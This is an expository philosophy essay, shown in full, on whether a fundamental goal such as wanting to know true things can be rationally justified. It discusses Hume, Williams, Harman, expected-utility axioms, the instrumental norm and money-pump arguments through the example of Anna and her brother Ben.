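# Can a Fundamental Goal Be Rationally Justified? Moral Realism, Value-Relativism and the Pursuit of Knowledge

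## What is being asked when we ask whether a fundamental goal is rational?

A person whose fundamental goal is to know true things wants to know them for their own sake. Philosophers also call such a goal a terminal or final end, and they have long disagreed about whether anyone can justify one. Some think a fundamental goal can be correct or mistaken, much as a belief can. Others think people simply have the fundamental goals they have, and that justification can only begin once some goal is in place. The dispute belongs partly to the theory of practical reason, the capacity to work out by reflection what to do, and partly to metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. *Metaethics* (Sayre-McCord, 2007) also includes in that field the links between values, reasons for action and human motivation.

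Suppose Anna spends her evenings reading about the extinction of the dinosaurs. A friend asks why, and she says she wants to find out what caused it. The friend points out that the answer will make no difference to her life, and asks why she wants it anyway. She says she wants to know true things, and this is one of them. When the friend asks why she wants to know true things, she has no further goal to name.

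In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume put the same kind of questions to an imaginary man who exercises. The man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. Or he wants health because his work requires it, works because he wants money, and wants money because it buys pleasure, but again he can give no further reason. Hume thought that every such chain of reasons must stop somewhere, since people cannot want each thing only for the sake of the next without end.

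The earlier links in these chains are instrumental goals, which a person has because reaching them helps with another goal. A goal can be both instrumental and fundamental. Anna's habit of finding things out probably helps her at work, and she may be glad that it does, but her goal is fundamental as long as she would still want to know things even if it stopped being useful. A fundamental goal also need not be a person's most important one. Anna may also want her children to flourish, for their own sake, and care about that much more.

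"Why do you want that?" is ambiguous, and much of the dispute depends on the ambiguity. It can be a request for some further purpose that the goal serves. A goal has no such purpose so far as it is fundamental, so in this sense the question has no answer. But it can also be a request for reasons to have the goal, and the lack of a further purpose does not show that there are none. (Hume thought that reason could not supply these either, but that claim needs a separate argument.) Anna's wanting knowledge for its own sake does not show that knowledge has final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, because people can want worthless things for their own sake. A thing's final value can also come from something outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a dress that people prize for its own sake, above an exact replica, because Princess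 Diana owned it.

### Three questions about one goal

Someone who asks whether Anna's goal is rational may want to know whether it fits with her other goals, whether she has reason to hold it, or whether it is morally acceptable, and these questions can have different answers.

Fit is a matter of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together, whatever their content. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, describe someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike. An observer can see that something is wrong with this combination without knowing whether the shopping is worth doing. Anna would make the same mistake if she intended to find out what killed the dinosaurs, believed she never would unless she read the papers that attack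 her favourite theory, and did not intend to read them. She could resolve the conflict either by reading the papers or by dropping the goal, and on a widely discussed reading of the coherence requirement, it favours neither.

A person can also be coherent without having a good reason to act as they do. Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt a case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If Jo does not intend to use the cleaver, she is incoherent. Intending to use it would remove the incoherence, but few people would conclude that her murderous plan gives her a good reason to pick the cleaver up. If it did, anyone could create reasons for any atrocity by adopting a suitable goal. This is a standing difficulty for the Humean view that all of a person's reasons for action depend on what that person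 desires or cares about.

When we ask whether Anna has reason to hold her goal, we are asking about normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action, an attitude or a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes these from motivating reasons, the reasons for which someone acts. Anna's motivating reason for reading is that she expects to learn what happened to the dinosaurs. Whether this also counts in favour of spending her evenings reading is a separate question.

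Even a sensible person with ordinary goals can be coherent without doing what she has most reason to do. In a well-known case recounted by Kiesewetter and Worsnip, Lois does not know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, yet Lois is not irrational if she eats it. Similarly, Anna might be perfectly consistent and have no reason to care about truth, or have an excellent reason that she has never noticed. Some of the dispute over "rational goals" is about what the word "rational" means. Because of cases like these, some philosophers, including John Broome, use it only for coherence. Others, including most epistemologists, also call a person irrational when she fails to respond to the reasons that her evidence makes available.

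Moral acceptability is different again. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, borrows Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats and steals whenever it suits him. Railton's Knave agrees that justice is real and that his own attitude is unjust, but asks why that should matter to him. On Railton's view, Knave need not have misunderstood anything, because moral requirements can apply to him even though he may still have no reason to obey them. Kantians would deny this, since they hold that reason itself ultimately requires people to act morally, but even stating the disagreement requires treating "is it wrong?" and "has he reason not to?" as two questions. Conversely, a man whose fundamental goal is never to step on the cracks in the pavement wrongs nobody, but it is hard to think of anything to be said for his goal.

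### Moral premises and other normative premises

A moral premise is a claim about what is morally right, wrong, owed or virtuous, such as "A doctor owes it to her patients to find out whether the drug works." Many other claims bear on what people should do, want or believe without being moral in this sense. "Given the fossil record, Anna ought to think that an asteroid was to blame" is about evidence. "Understanding where we came from makes Anna's life go better" is about her own good, and "Anna ought to take the means to her own ends" is about coherence.

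A case for Anna's goal could avoid every moral premise and still contain a normative one. Even the modest argument that knowledge is useful relies on one. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that the instrumental principle, which tells people to take the necessary means to their ends, is itself an objective norm if it binds at all, because it applies to people whether or not they want to comply with it. Someone who rejects all objective norms as unscientific, but recommends truth-seeking as the rational means to everything else, needs to explain how these positions are consistent.

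The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) says it is "strikingly hard" to say which claims count as moral. People who argue about moral realism mostly have to move between an intuitive sense of which claims are at issue and some explicit, disputed account of what those claims have in common. Intellectual honesty is a borderline case. A person who refuses to look at the evidence against her may be doing something morally wrong, or she may just be inquiring badly. A rough test of whether a claim is moral is whether ignoring it would make her guilty of something or leave her owing somebody something, though this test won't settle every case.

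### More positions than realism and relativism

The question about fundamental goals has many possible answers besides moral realism, according to which there are moral facts that a goal can get wrong, and relativism, according to which every goal is right for whoever has it. Philosophers developed the positions below mainly for moral claims, but each has a counterpart for claims about what is worth wanting.

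| Position | On "stealing is wrong" | On "knowing true things is worth wanting" |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist moral realism | True whatever anyone's attitudes are, because of natural facts that fit a scientific picture of the world | True or false because of natural facts, for instance about what benefits people |
| Non-naturalist moral realism | True whatever anyone's attitudes are, because of a moral fact that does not reduce to natural ones | True or false because of an irreducible fact about value |
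| Error theory | Tries to state a fact and fails, because nothing has the property of being wrong | Fails in the same way, because nothing has the property of being worth wanting |
| Expressivism | Expresses disapproval of stealing and does not describe a fact | Expresses approval of seeking knowledge, or a plan to seek it |
| Subjectivism | Reports the speaker's own disapproval, and is true if she does disapprove | True when Anna says it, provided that she does approve |
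| Value-relativism | True relative to the values of some persons, groups or cultures, and perhaps false relative to others | True relative to Anna's values, perhaps false relative to her neighbour's |
| Constructivism | True if it follows from the standpoint of someone who already values things | True for Anna if it follows from her standpoint, or, on Kantian versions, from what anyone is committed to in willing anything |

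Relativism is opposed to absolutism, the view that moral claims are true without reference to any individual or group, so a relativist can also be a realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of someone who holds that different duties bind members of different social castes, and that this is an objective fact about the universe. Realism in its stricter sense is opposed to error theory, expressivism, and the view that moral facts depend on what people think or feel.

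The entry on moral realism defines "realism" more loosely, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. It treats independence from human attitudes as a further commitment that some accounts add. By that standard a subjectivist could count as a realist, since subjectivists take "stealing is wrong" to report the speaker's disapproval, and that report is sometimes true. Railton lists thirteen dimensions along which views called realism can vary. This report uses "moral realism" in the stricter sense, to mean that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

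For Anna, the most important omission is normative realism, the wider view that some claims about reasons or value, moral or not, are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, David Enoch defends irreducibly normative truths that inquirers discover rather than create, and the abstract states the position without mentioning morality. Enoch later defended moral realism too, but Björnsson and Francén Olinder report in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism* that he argues that normative realism and a general case for moral objectivity together support his full moral view without entailing it. So a person can hold that knowledge is objectively worth having, and that someone indifferent to it is missing something, without thinking that the indifferent person does anything immoral. Railton's naturalism also leaves room for this,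 since he gives an account of what is good for a person before he turns to morality.

Conversely, moral realism could be true without justifying Anna's goal. There might be moral facts about cruelty and promises but none about curiosity. Railton is a moral realist who holds that a person's reasons for action come from her own ends, so on his account even a true moral claim in favour of seeking the truth might give a particular person no reason to seek it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, goes further and argues that even knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

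People who deny objective value can still criticise goals as mistaken. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe two ways Humeans do this. A desire for leisure may get in the way of professional success that the same person cares about more, or a desire may rest on a false belief about the thing desired. Both criticisms rely only on the person's own attitudes and ordinary facts. It is less clear how far they apply to a fundamental goal, one that isn't held for the sake of any other.

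### What "knowing true things" can mean

Anna's goal also needs to be stated more precisely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* describes one conception on which a belief is rational when it suitably promotes an epistemic goal, a goal concerning truth or knowledge. If that conception is right, different versions of the goal will yield different standards for good belief.

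Having true beliefs and avoiding false ones are different aims that can conflict, though they sound like one. Someone who cared only about having true beliefs would do well to believe every claim she met together with its denial, since one of each pair is normally true. If she cared only about avoiding false beliefs, she could succeed by believing nothing. Any sane inquirer has both aims and must decide how much risk of error a new belief is worth.

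Knowledge seems to require more than true belief. Plato raised the point in the *Meno* with the example of the road to Larissa. A traveller who has merely guessed the right road gets there just as well as one who knows it. Plato's explanation was that knowledge is better because it is more stable. If the road starts off in what looks like the wrong direction, the traveller who knows it will press on, while the other may lose confidence and turn back. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires. A person who reads the correct time off a stopped clock has a true belief and decent grounds for it, yet most philosophers deny that she knows the time. They also disagree about whether this further element is worth having. Linda Zagzebski compares a true belief with a good cup of coffee, which is no better for having come from a reliable machine. She takes this to show that reliability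 alone cannot explain why knowledge is better than true belief.

Understanding is a further candidate. Anna could know a long list of facts about the late Cretaceous without grasping how they relate to one another. Greco (2021), in *The value of knowledge*, reports Duncan Pritchard's view that understanding, rather than knowledge, is especially valuable because only understanding is a genuine intellectual achievement.

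Or Anna may want answers to the questions she has chosen and have no interest in truths as such. Much curiosity works this way. Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, quotes Alvin Goldman's remark that the extinction of the dinosaurs fascinates people although knowing its cause would have no material impact on their lives. People are fascinated in this way by some subjects and not others.

Unless something more specific is at issue, we can take Anna to mean that she wants to have true beliefs and avoid false ones on whatever questions come up, and to hold her beliefs on good grounds rather than by luck. Believing nothing would keep her from error, but it would not satisfy her. She does not claim that all truths matter equally.

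## Why do some philosophers think fundamental values are simply given?

Anna's brother Ben does not share her goal. He finds things out when he needs to, and otherwise he would rather be comfortable. He can agree with Anna on every fact about dinosaurs, libraries and his own psychology, and still not want what she wants. Philosophers in the Humean tradition think neither of them has made a mistake. In their view, people start with whatever fundamental goals they have and can only reason from those.

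### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume attacks the idea that people ought to govern their passions by reason. ("Passion" is his word for desires and emotions alike.) He argues that people reason either by comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, or by learning from experience what causes what, and that neither kind of reasoning moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Learning that one thing causes another cannot matter to him if he is indifferent to both. Hume infers that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only an opposing impulse could do that. He thinks people who believe they feel reason resisting a passion are often feeling a calm desire, such as the love of life or kindness to children, which they mistake for reason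 because it causes so little commotion. Anna's steady wish to know things would be easy to mistake in this way.

His second argument is about truth. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later chapter of the same book, gives it in a compact form:

1. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood.
2. Something can be true or false only if it can agree or disagree with how things are, whether with the relations between ideas or with matters of fact.
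3. Passions, acts of will and actions cannot agree or disagree with how things are.
4. So they can be neither true nor false, and can neither conform to reason nor conflict with it.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. In the earlier chapter Hume defends it by saying that an angry man is simply in a certain state, as when he is thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. His anger does not represent anything, so it cannot be inaccurate. Anna's belief that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs does represent something, and it is false if something else killed them, but her wish to know what killed them cannot be false in that way.

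People do call desires unreasonable, but Hume says a passion can be unreasonable in only two senses. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve what she wants. In his example, I see a fruit from a distance and wrongly believe it is delicious, and then I go the wrong way about reaching it. Even in these cases, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and not the passion. My longing for the fruit stops once someone convinces me that it tastes bad.

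Without such an error, reason can neither justify a passion nor condemn it. Hume accepts that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ..." Nor would it be contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. He does not recommend these preferences. In the later chapter he says that actions can deserve praise or blame but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable, so he can condemn a man who would sacrifice the world, but he cannot call him unreasonable.

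If the argument works, nobody can show that Anna's fundamental goal is contrary to reason, but she also cannot show that reason supports it or that Ben ought to share it.

The argument has at least two weak points. Hume's comparison of anger with height is poor because people are usually angry with somebody about something, and Anna's desire is certainly about the dinosaurs. But a defender can drop the comparison and keep the main idea, which is that Anna's belief is at fault if it doesn't match the world, while her desire isn't at fault merely because the world doesn't match it.

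The other weak point matters more here. Hume accepts that a passion can be unreasonable when it rests on a false judgement about what exists, what causes what, or what will bring pleasure or pain. But suppose there are also truths about what is worth wanting, and Ben is indifferent to knowledge because he falsely believes it is worthless. His indifference would then rest on a mistake, much as the longing for the fruit does. To rule this out, Hume needs to show that there are no such truths to discover by reasoning, and his point that passions represent nothing does not show this.

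Hume does offer separate arguments about morality. One, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the Influence Argument, is that moral distinctions can influence what people do but reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone. In another, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, passions, volitions and thoughts, but will not find the vice until he looks inward and notices a feeling of disapproval.

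Someone could say the same about knowledge. However closely we look at Anna's knowing what killed the dinosaurs, we find a true belief, some evidence and perhaps some pleasure, and no extra ingredient called worth. But a naturalist realist would answer that the worth might consist in facts of just this kind, and a non-naturalist would answer that it was never the sort of thing one finds by inspection. So Hume's famous conclusion about the finger depends on a view about value as well as a view about desire. (How exactly he meant these arguments is itself a matter of "heated debate", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*.)

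### Williams and Owen Wingrave

The twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams reached a similar conclusion about reasons for action without relying on Hume's account of the passions. In *Internal and external reasons*, he distinguishes two readings of the claim that a person has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if doing it would serve one of the person's motives, while on the external reading it can be true whatever those motives are. Williams argues that external claims are all false, confused, or misleading ways of saying something else.

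Williams calls all of a person's motives her "subjective motivational set". It includes desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things, and much of it may be unselfish. Not everything in the set gives her a reason to act. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has and drinking it would be rational given what he believes. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, because she is ignorant of some fact that would motivate her if she knew it.

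In later papers Williams restated the condition, saying that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to doing it from the motivations she already has. Deliberation in his sense includes much more than finding means. A person may work out how to fit two aims into one week, which of two conflicting aims she cares about more, or what would make for an entertaining evening, given that she wants one. She may also imagine in detail what it would be like to get something, and as a result stop wanting it or start wanting it. So Williams thinks deliberation can change a person's motivations, which are given only in the sense that deliberation has to start from them.

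This makes it hard to be confident that Ben has no reason to care about knowledge. If he hates being taken in by salesmen, or still remembers enjoying puzzles as a boy, he may be able to reason soundly from those motives to spending his evenings in the library, as Anna does. (How far we can idealise a person's desires in this way is a large, separate question.) Williams makes a similar point about a man who needs medicine but says he has no interest in staying healthy. If we insist that he has a reason to take it, we are probably assuming that at some level he must want to be well.

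To isolate the external sense, we need someone about whom no such assumption is plausible. Williams uses Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist, however long he thought about it. His family would not withdraw their claim if they learned this, because they mean that there is a reason for him to join whatever his motivations.

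Williams's argument against external reasons starts from the premise that if something is a reason for action, someone must be able to act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did. An external reason cannot by itself explain Owen's enlisting, since it is supposed to hold even while he has no motive to enlist. His *believing* in it might explain it, but a man who believes that family honour is a reason to enlist already has a motive to do so, and an internal claim is then true of him. So the external claim must be about how he comes to have the belief. The defender of external reasons needs Owen to acquire the motive by considering the matter rightly, rather than by being swept away by his family's speeches. The external claim therefore amounts to saying that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would be moved to enlist, whatever he had wanted beforehand. Williams sees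 no way for that to be true, because if Owen can reason from his present motives to the new one, the reason was already internal, and if he can't, he has nothing to deliberate from.

The main dispute is over whether a reason must be reachable from a person's present motives. Williams's opponent can say that Owen might come to see rightly what honour is worth by growing up or being converted, without inferring this from what he cared about before, and that what he then sees was already true of him. Williams admits that there are no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion. He thinks this vagueness is harmless to his own view but awkward for his opponents, who want to call Owen irrational and so must say exactly which rule of thought he has broken. But an opponent who claims only that Owen is missing something true need not call him irrational. Scholars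 also disagree about what Williams's argument is. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* lists weaknesses in four versions of the standard reading and suggests that philosophers have widely misunderstood the original paper.

Williams leaves plenty of room for criticism. It may be sensible to tell a man that he is cruel, selfish, inconsiderate or imprudent, or that things would go much better if he were different. But Williams calls it "bluff" to suggest that the man is also irrational because he isn't moved. By the same standard, Anna may be right that Ben is incurious, but she cannot add that this shows a failure of reason.

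### Harman's relativism about moral demands

Williams avoids assuming that "Owen ought to enlist" means the same as "Owen has reason to enlist". The American philosopher Gilbert Harman connects moral demands much more closely with people's motives, which leads him to moral relativism.

Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* distinguishes three versions of moral relativism. Normative moral relativism holds, roughly, that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. Moral judgement relativism, a view about meaning, holds that moral judgements implicitly refer to some person, group or set of standards. Meta-ethical relativism, a view about truth and justification, holds that conflicting moral judgements can both be correct. Harman accepts a form of each, according to the encyclopedia article *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*.

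The word "ultimate" matters in the first version because different demands can apply to different people without relativism being true. A driver in France ought to keep right and a driver in Britain ought to keep left, but both are subject to the deeper demand not to endanger others, which explains the difference given where each is driving. According to a handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, relativism of this kind requires two people who are both subject to some moral demands, one demand that applies to only one of them, and no further demand on both that explains the difference given their situations.

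Harman believes in such cases because he thinks a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it or fails to accept it merely out of ignorance. If two well-informed people accept different ultimate demands, then different ultimate demands apply to them. This fits the abstract of an earlier paper, reproduced on PhilPeople, in which he says that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about their relations with one another. He adds that an important class of moral judgements, including judgements that a particular person ought or ought not to have done something, makes sense only in relation to some such agreement. If a hired killer grew up in a gang, cares only about its members and fully understands what he does to everyone else, Harman's condition implies that the demand not to kill outsiders does not apply to him, though the rest of us can still hate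 what he does and lock him up.

Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the condition. Critics have also argued that the reasoning behind such views relies on an ambiguity. Tilley (2004), in *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, discusses a closely related relativism, on which a person's moral requirements depend on her desires or interests. He reports that since 1958 philosophers have often objected that the main argument for it uses "reason" in two senses. It is plausible that if the killer ought to stop, something counts in favour of his stopping. It is also plausible that he will not stop unless something moves him to. But these claims are about different things, and the argument works only if both are true in the same sense of "reason". An internalist like Williams will say that there is such a sense, but he has to argue for this.

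Relativism does not entail a tolerant and open society, as Bourke points out in *Truth, Transcendence, and the Good*, even if the most tolerant members of such a society happen to be relativists. Many people find relativism attractive because it seems to support tolerance, but "everyone ought to tolerate everyone else's values" is itself a claim about what people ought to do. If relativism is correct, that claim is true relative to some values and false relative to others. A relativist who belongs to a crusading sect can therefore crusade without acting against their own values.

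Bourke goes further and argues that relativism is a disguised nihilism, partly because it lets the same value statement be both true and false. A relativist can answer that "true relative to Anna's values" and "false relative to Ben's" no more contradict each other than "legal in France" and "illegal in Britain". Relativism about value doesn't imply relativism about facts such as what killed the dinosaurs. It also doesn't make people infallible about value, since Harman's condition explicitly allows a demand to bind someone who rejects it out of ignorance. Relativism gives Anna no reason to care less about knowing things. She might have cared more if she had thought her goal was objectively valuable, but relativism by itself doesn't imply that she should give up a goal that isn't.

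### Utility theory and the choice of ends

The standard mathematical theory of rational choice has a similar restriction built into it. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences satisfy a few conditions, we can represent them with numbers, called utilities. The preferences in question are between lotteries, meaning any options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Textbooks now usually list four axioms:

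- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If she likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- *Continuity.* If she prefers a first outcome to a second and the second to a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good to her as the second for certain.
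- *Independence.* If she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after both have been diluted in the same way, with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms.

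Suppose Anna's evening will go in one of three ways. She learns what she wanted to know in a cold library, relaxes on the sofa and learns nothing, or sits on a delayed train and gets neither knowledge nor comfort. She gives these outcomes utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0. Ben faces the same three possibilities but gives the library 0.4, the sofa 1 and the train 0.

| Option | Expected utility for Anna | Expected utility for Ben |
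|---|---|---|
| Knowledge for certain | 1 | 0.4 |
| Comfort for certain | 0.4 | 1 |
| Even chance of knowledge or neither | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Even chance of comfort or neither | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Given a choice between the library and the sofa, Anna picks the library and Ben picks the sofa. If the library might be closed, setting out gives each of them an even chance of gaining knowledge or spending the evening on the train. Anna still goes, because going has an expected value of 0.5 for her and the sofa has a value of 0.4. Ben stays at home, because for him going is worth only 0.2 and the sofa is worth 1.

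Anna's and Ben's preferences both satisfy every axiom. Each person ranks all the options by a single number, so their preferences are complete and transitive. They satisfy continuity because Anna values a 40% chance of knowledge, with the train otherwise, exactly as much as certain comfort, and Ben values a 40% chance of comfort, with the train otherwise, exactly as much as certain knowledge. The last two rows illustrate independence, since combining knowledge and comfort with the same chance of the train halves both numbers and leaves each person's ranking unchanged.

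The endpoints of the scale, 0 and 1, are arbitrary, and the 0.4 reflects only which gambles Anna would accept. We therefore can't infer that she enjoys knowledge two and a half times as much as comfort, or that she enjoys knowledge as much as Ben enjoys his sofa. More importantly, none of the axioms mentions what the outcomes are, so the arithmetic would be the same if we replaced "knowledge" with "counting blades of grass" or with something cruel.

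So utility theory gives no reason to prefer Anna's values to Ben's, but such a reason may still exist. The rules of valid argument don't settle which premises are true either, and nobody concludes from this that none are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes decision theory, on one view, as a theory of which means to take to certain ends, and allows those ends to be either satisfying preferences or bringing about valuable states of affairs. Someone who thinks that knowledge really is worth more than comfort can assign utilities that reflect that judgement and use the same mathematics.

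The theory is stricter than Hume in one respect, because it requires preferences to be transitive. A man who prefers the library to the sofa, the sofa to the train and the train to the library violates this requirement. But he need not have any false belief, so on Hume's strict account nothing in his preferences is contrary to reason. If we still think something is wrong with him, we are holding him to a requirement that does not come from any of his desires.

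### Is "take the means to your ends" a norm of reason?

Christine Korsgaard and Jean Hampton, two critics of the Humean view, press this point about the simplest requirement, that a person ought to take the means to whatever goals she has. Many people who agree with Hume about fundamental goals accept it. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, sets out the objection before replying to it. Anna wants to know about dinosaurs, so she ought to read the papers. But the requirement to take the means cannot come from that desire, because she would be under the same requirement if she wanted something else. Nor can it come from a general desire to take the means to her ends, since she might lack that desire and the requirement would still seem to apply. So it looks like a norm that binds people whatever they want. Once Humeans accept one such norm, they have no principled ground for ruling out others,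 including norms about which ends to have.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard makes the stronger claim that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone. She argues that unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing can require us to take the means to them. She therefore considers it incoherent to hold, as many Humeans do, that practical reason requires only that we take the means to our ends. Her explanation appeals to what it takes to be an agent.

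Finlay answers by denying that the norm exists. He argues that a genuine command of reason must pass two tests. It must be reasonable to expect people to comply with it, and it must be possible for them not to. The obvious formulations fail the first test. If a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by stealing it, the principle that he ought to take the necessary means would require him to steal it, though it might be more reasonable to drop the plan. Allowing him to give up the desire instead does not quite solve the problem. Someone who values world peace might believe that the only means to it is the slaughter of half the world's population, and she could despair of peace but go on valuing it without being unreasonable. Finlay therefore restates the norm as a requirement on intentions. If you intend an end and believe that an action is necessary for it, you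 ought either to intend that action or to stop intending the end.

This version is reasonable, but Finlay thinks nobody can violate it. To intend an end is to intend to do what brings it about, so a person who does not intend the means she believes necessary does not really intend the end. He considers a smoker who resolves never to smoke another cigarette and later lights one. The smoker may still wish he had stopped and promise himself that this one is the last. But Finlay cannot imagine him lighting up while still intending never to smoke again. He has given up the intention, at least for the moment. On this account, the supposed norm is a truth about what intending is, not a requirement of reason.

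This defence of Hume is consistent, but it commits Finlay to denying that anyone could be like Kiesewetter and Worsnip's shopper, who intends to get groceries but does not intend to get on the bike she believes she needs. On his view, she has either dropped the plan or lost track of what it requires. Lapses of attention are a difficulty for this view. Finlay concedes that people can fail to do what they believe necessary for a goal that has slipped their minds, but he suggests that this may be a failure of memory, or that the person does not really have the intention at that moment. The second suggestion comes close to making his thesis true by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality, there is considerable agreement that a person in the shopper's position violates some requirement. Philosophers disagree about which requirement it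 is, and about whether she has any reason to comply with it.

Finlay still has to explain ordinary advice, such as "if you want to understand the extinction, you ought to read this." He takes "ought" to be relative to an end. Anna ought to stay up reading relative to her desire to know, but ought not to relative to her desire for a good night's sleep. The advice is about what would serve the end, and she can fail to follow it through ignorance or confusion. Failing to satisfy a desire always matters from the standpoint of that desire, so nothing outside the desire is needed to explain why failing matters.

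Humeans who find this too radical can take a different line, which David Sobel's work suggests. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, is replying to Joseph Raz's claim that instrumental rationality is a myth, but his distinction between reasons and rationality also bears on Korsgaard and Hampton's objection. He defends the Humean view, which he calls subjectivism, as a theory of reasons and not of rationality. The petrol drinker, for example, has no reason to drink but may be thinking perfectly well. Rationality is about whether a person manages her own aims and judgements properly, and Sobel compares it to the validity of an argument as opposed to the truth of its premises. A subjectivist can therefore agree that Anna is irrational if she ignores the means to her ends, whatever they are, and still hold that all of her reasons come from what she cares about.

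One of Sobel's examples also challenges Korsgaard's stronger claim. In it, you think it would be crazy to go to a party, but you decide to go anyway and forget to bring beer. You have made a practical mistake even though you think the end is not worth pursuing. If so, whether you are bound to take the means does not seem to depend on whether you were right to adopt the end.

Korsgaard and Hampton can ask why anyone should care about being rational in this sense. If there is a reason to care, the subjectivist must trace it to the person's concerns, and some people may have no concern that supports it. If there is no reason, calling someone irrational only describes her and gives her no reason to change. I do not think Sobel's distinction settles this, though a subjectivist could accept that there is no reason to care without giving up any part of her theory of reasons.

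Even if the objection succeeds completely, it does not justify Anna's end, because the instrumental norm applies equally to her and to Ben. Under that norm, she should go to the library and he should stay on the sofa. The objection weakens one argument that there could be no norms about which ends to have, but someone who wants to show that Anna's end is better than Ben's still has to propose such a norm and argue for it.

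## How far can a fundamental goal be criticised by its holder's own standards?

Hume allowed that a passion can be unreasonable when it rests on a mistake about the facts. Later philosophers, including some who share his doubts that goals can be correct or incorrect, have identified other faults. A person's goals can conflict with each other, depend on her ignorance, or be so vague that she cannot tell what would satisfy them. She can look for these faults in her own goals without first settling whether anything is objectively worth wanting.

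### Consistency

Anna has one winter to study dinosaurs. She could take a lecture course, read a stack of research papers, or volunteer on a dig. She compares these options by three things she wants from knowledge.

| What Anna wants | Best plan | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to many questions | Lectures | Papers | Dig |
| Good grounds for her answers | Papers | Dig | Lectures |
| Understanding how the facts fit together | Dig | Lectures | Papers |

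Between any two plans, she prefers the one that does better on more of these criteria. She therefore prefers the lectures to the papers, the papers to the dig, and the dig to the lectures. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes how cyclic preferences can arise in this way and in others that do not involve counting criteria. People who would never call themselves confused can easily end up with cyclic preferences.

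Suppose the organiser of all three plans has put Anna down for the lectures and lets her change plans for $5, and that she would pay more than $5 to swap any plan for one she prefers. She prefers the dig to the lectures, so she pays to change. She prefers the papers to the dig, so she pays again, and she prefers the lectures to the papers, so she pays a third time. She is now back on the lectures and $15 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many have taken it to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

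Anna would have to be rather short-sighted to fall for this. Frederic Schick, whom Rabinowicz quotes, objected that a person who sees what is coming can refuse an offer. Suppose Anna knows that the organiser will make these three offers and will stop as soon as she turns one down. She can reason backwards from the last. If she ever held the papers, she would pay to go back to the lectures. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with the lectures and $15 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with the dig, which she prefers, and only $5 poorer. So she accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having spent $5 to get a plan she likes better than her original one.

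A cleverer organiser can still take Anna's money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that works even on someone who knows every offer in advance. At the start, Anna can pay $5 to keep her place on the lectures and hear no more offers. If she declines, the organiser will offer her the papers for free, and if she declines those too, the dig for free. She knows she would accept the dig at that point, because she prefers it to the lectures. The second offer would therefore be a choice between the papers and the dig, and she would take the papers. So her first choice is between the lectures for $5 and the papers for free. She prefers the lectures by more than $5, so she pays for a place she already had.

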